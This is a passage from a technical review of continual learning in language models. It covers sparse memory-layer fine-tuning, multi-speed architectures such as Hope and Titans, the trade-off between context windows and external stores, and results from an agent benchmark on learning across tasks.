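The first factor measures how much the current batch uses the slot. N is the number of batches in a reference sample of general text, here 1,000, and m is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose the current batch uses slots 10,000 times in total. A slot with 50 of those uses that is also used in 999 reference batches scores about 0.000005, while a slot with 20 uses that is used in only three reference batches scores about 0.011. The learner trains the values of the top-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

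In the main experiment, the models learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases. Their performance on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the memory layer. The memory-layer model trained 500 slots for each fact and learned the new facts at least as well as the others. In a second experiment, with 1,824 Wikipedia passages, all three methods could learn the material equally well, but the memory layer again forgot much less.

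The values in the table contain about a billion numbers, so the memory model had far more parameters than the models it beat. It also started with better factual knowledge. The main results used a different optimiser for the memory layer than for the other methods, but the memory model still forgot less when all the methods used the same one.

The table's size is fixed, so training does not expand the hypothesis class, and new facts must eventually compete for slots. Lin and colleagues estimate that a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots. If each needed 100 slots of its own, 10,000 facts would fill the table. Facts can share slots, so the true limit is probably higher, and a test with 1,000 facts does not reach it.

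*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a smaller scale. The researchers took an existing half-billion-parameter model, replaced the feed-forward parts of three layers with memory tables, and trained the tables on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement. The memory model learned new facts quickly with little forgetting, while a fully fine-tuned model learned less and got worse at mathematics. This only partly supports the original finding, because the researchers did not test LoRA and their fully fine-tuned model had not learned the new task well. They also tried a different formula for choosing memory slots, which worked better on one set of questions and worse on another.

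### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose a network whose parts go on learning during use, each at its own pace. In their architecture, Hope, a chain of feed-forward blocks replaces the usual single block. If one block updates every 512 tokens and another every 2,048, then over a text of 8,192 tokens the first updates 16 times and the second four times. The fast block adapts quickly, and a slower block may still hold what the fast one loses. Hope also contains a memory, based on an earlier design called Titans, that learns how to change itself.

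To test continual learning, the researchers converted existing Llama models to this design and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. On three text-classification problems in which new labels kept arriving, the converted models were more accurate than the original models with examples in the prompt, elastic weight consolidation, and a method with a separate external learner. The original models had received the same extra training, so the comparison with them controls for the additional data.

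In another test, the models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English from material in their context. The ordinary model could learn each language separately but did much worse when it had to learn one after the other. Hope improved as the researchers added blocks with different speeds, and with three extra levels it almost matched the scores the ordinary model got when it learned the languages separately.

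Some of the evidence for the design is less direct. Removing the multi-speed blocks from a Hope model lowered its average accuracy on reasoning questions from 58.1% to 57.3%, a small difference on tests that do not involve continual learning. The researchers state that every component contributes, but removing one slightly improved the model's predictions of text. They also did not compare Hope with another promising method, partly because Hope uses more memory.

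No code for Titans was public, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt it from its description, parts of which were ambiguous. Their version did not always beat established methods on text, forecasting and recommendation problems, which they attribute to the way it processes data in chunks. However, adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone. They did not test Hope, which builds on the Titans design.

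Hope is a fixed-class learner, because the number and size of its blocks stay the same as it learns. Behrouz and colleagues regard catastrophic forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited capacity must discard something to make room for new information. They do not claim to have solved it.

### Context and external stores

A language model can also learn from text in its context window, such as instructions, examples or records of earlier work, without any change to its weights. If f is the function that the frozen network computes, c the text and x the question, the model answers with

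h(x) = f(c, x).

Changing the text c in the context window changes the function h that the model computes, so the text selects among functions that the model can already compute. A window of 128,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 2.1 million bits, which limits how many functions the text can select. The weights of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 10,000 times as much memory. A longer window would enlarge the class, but the model loses what it learned from any text that leaves the window.

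The context window preserves detail well while the text is in it, because attention can access every token. Behrouz and colleagues trained several models from scratch and tested them on retrieving one of many labelled items from 16,000 tokens of text. A transformer scored 61.4%, and Hope, which compresses what it reads into a memory of fixed size, scored 14.8%. But compression has the advantage on very long texts. After fine-tuning for one such test, Hope still performed well at 10 million tokens, whereas large models without this fine-tuning failed at around 128,000 to 256,000.

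An external store removes the limit on how much the system can keep. A million random four-digit codes amount to 13.3 million bits, too many for the window in the example above, but the system can keep them in the store, look up one code and place only that in the window. Each new code lets the whole system compute a function it could not compute before, as each stored example does for a nearest-neighbour learner. The network's own hypothesis class does not change, and the system would have to work through the codes in several steps to answer a question that depends on all of them at once.

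A store avoids overwriting, but the system must find its contents to use them. Lin and colleagues consider retrieval the natural method for facts today, and acknowledge that they tested their memory layer only on facts. They doubt that retrieval would work as well for reasoning or programming, where the useful lesson from an earlier mistake may be hard to look up. Hou and colleagues describe stores that hold more than documents, including libraries of reusable skills and rules that an agent revises after feedback.

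Some current products also use stores of this kind to learn between releases. In 2025, Behrouz and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both described deployed language models as largely static. Developers change the weights when they release a new version. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, describes the agent products Claude Cowork and Codex as retaining experience through built-in procedures for memory and skills. These descriptions do not establish whether any developer also updates a deployed model's weights between releases.

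### How well agents learn from experience

*Continual Learning Exam* tests whether agents can use what they learned in earlier assignments. It has 120 tasks based on professional work, each with five levels. In one task, the agent maintains a processor design. It identifies which bug fixes matter, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Later levels draw on results from earlier ones. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and a level it never reaches counts as failed.

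The researchers tested 17 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory. Every model's weights stayed frozen, but the harness could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. Agents had a single attempt at each level in one run, while in another they received feedback after a failure and could try once more.

| Agent | Levels passed, one attempt | Levels passed, feedback and a second attempt | Tasks completed, feedback and a second attempt |
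|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 42.17% | 47.67% | 23.33% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 27.00% | 40.17% | 19.17% |
| Hermes-Agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.33% | 33.67% | 15.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.83% | 33.17% | 17.50% |

The rule about unreached levels makes the scores lower than the agents' success rates on the levels they attempted. With feedback, the best agent reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286, or 76% of those it reached. The grading is also strict, because a submission must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages about 27 items. An automated grader agreed with human judgements on 96.86% of individual items. If its errors were independent and it made them at the same rate on satisfied items, a perfect submission would pass only about 42% of the time. Errors probably cluster in certain submissions, so the real effect is likely to be smaller,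 but agreement on single items is weak evidence of agreement on whole levels.

With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.17% of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.75% in the OpenClaw harness. Since the weights were identical, the difference came from the surrounding software. Hermes-Agent's higher score could reflect better memory, but also better use of tools or handling of files within a single level.

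The exam results do not yet distinguish between these explanations. With feedback and a second attempt, the median gain across the 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points, but this figure combines the effect of the feedback with that of the extra attempt. Measuring what agents gain from experience on earlier tasks would require running the same agents again with their notes and skills erased before each task. *Continual Learning Exam* describes this comparison as a separate experiment and reports no results for it.
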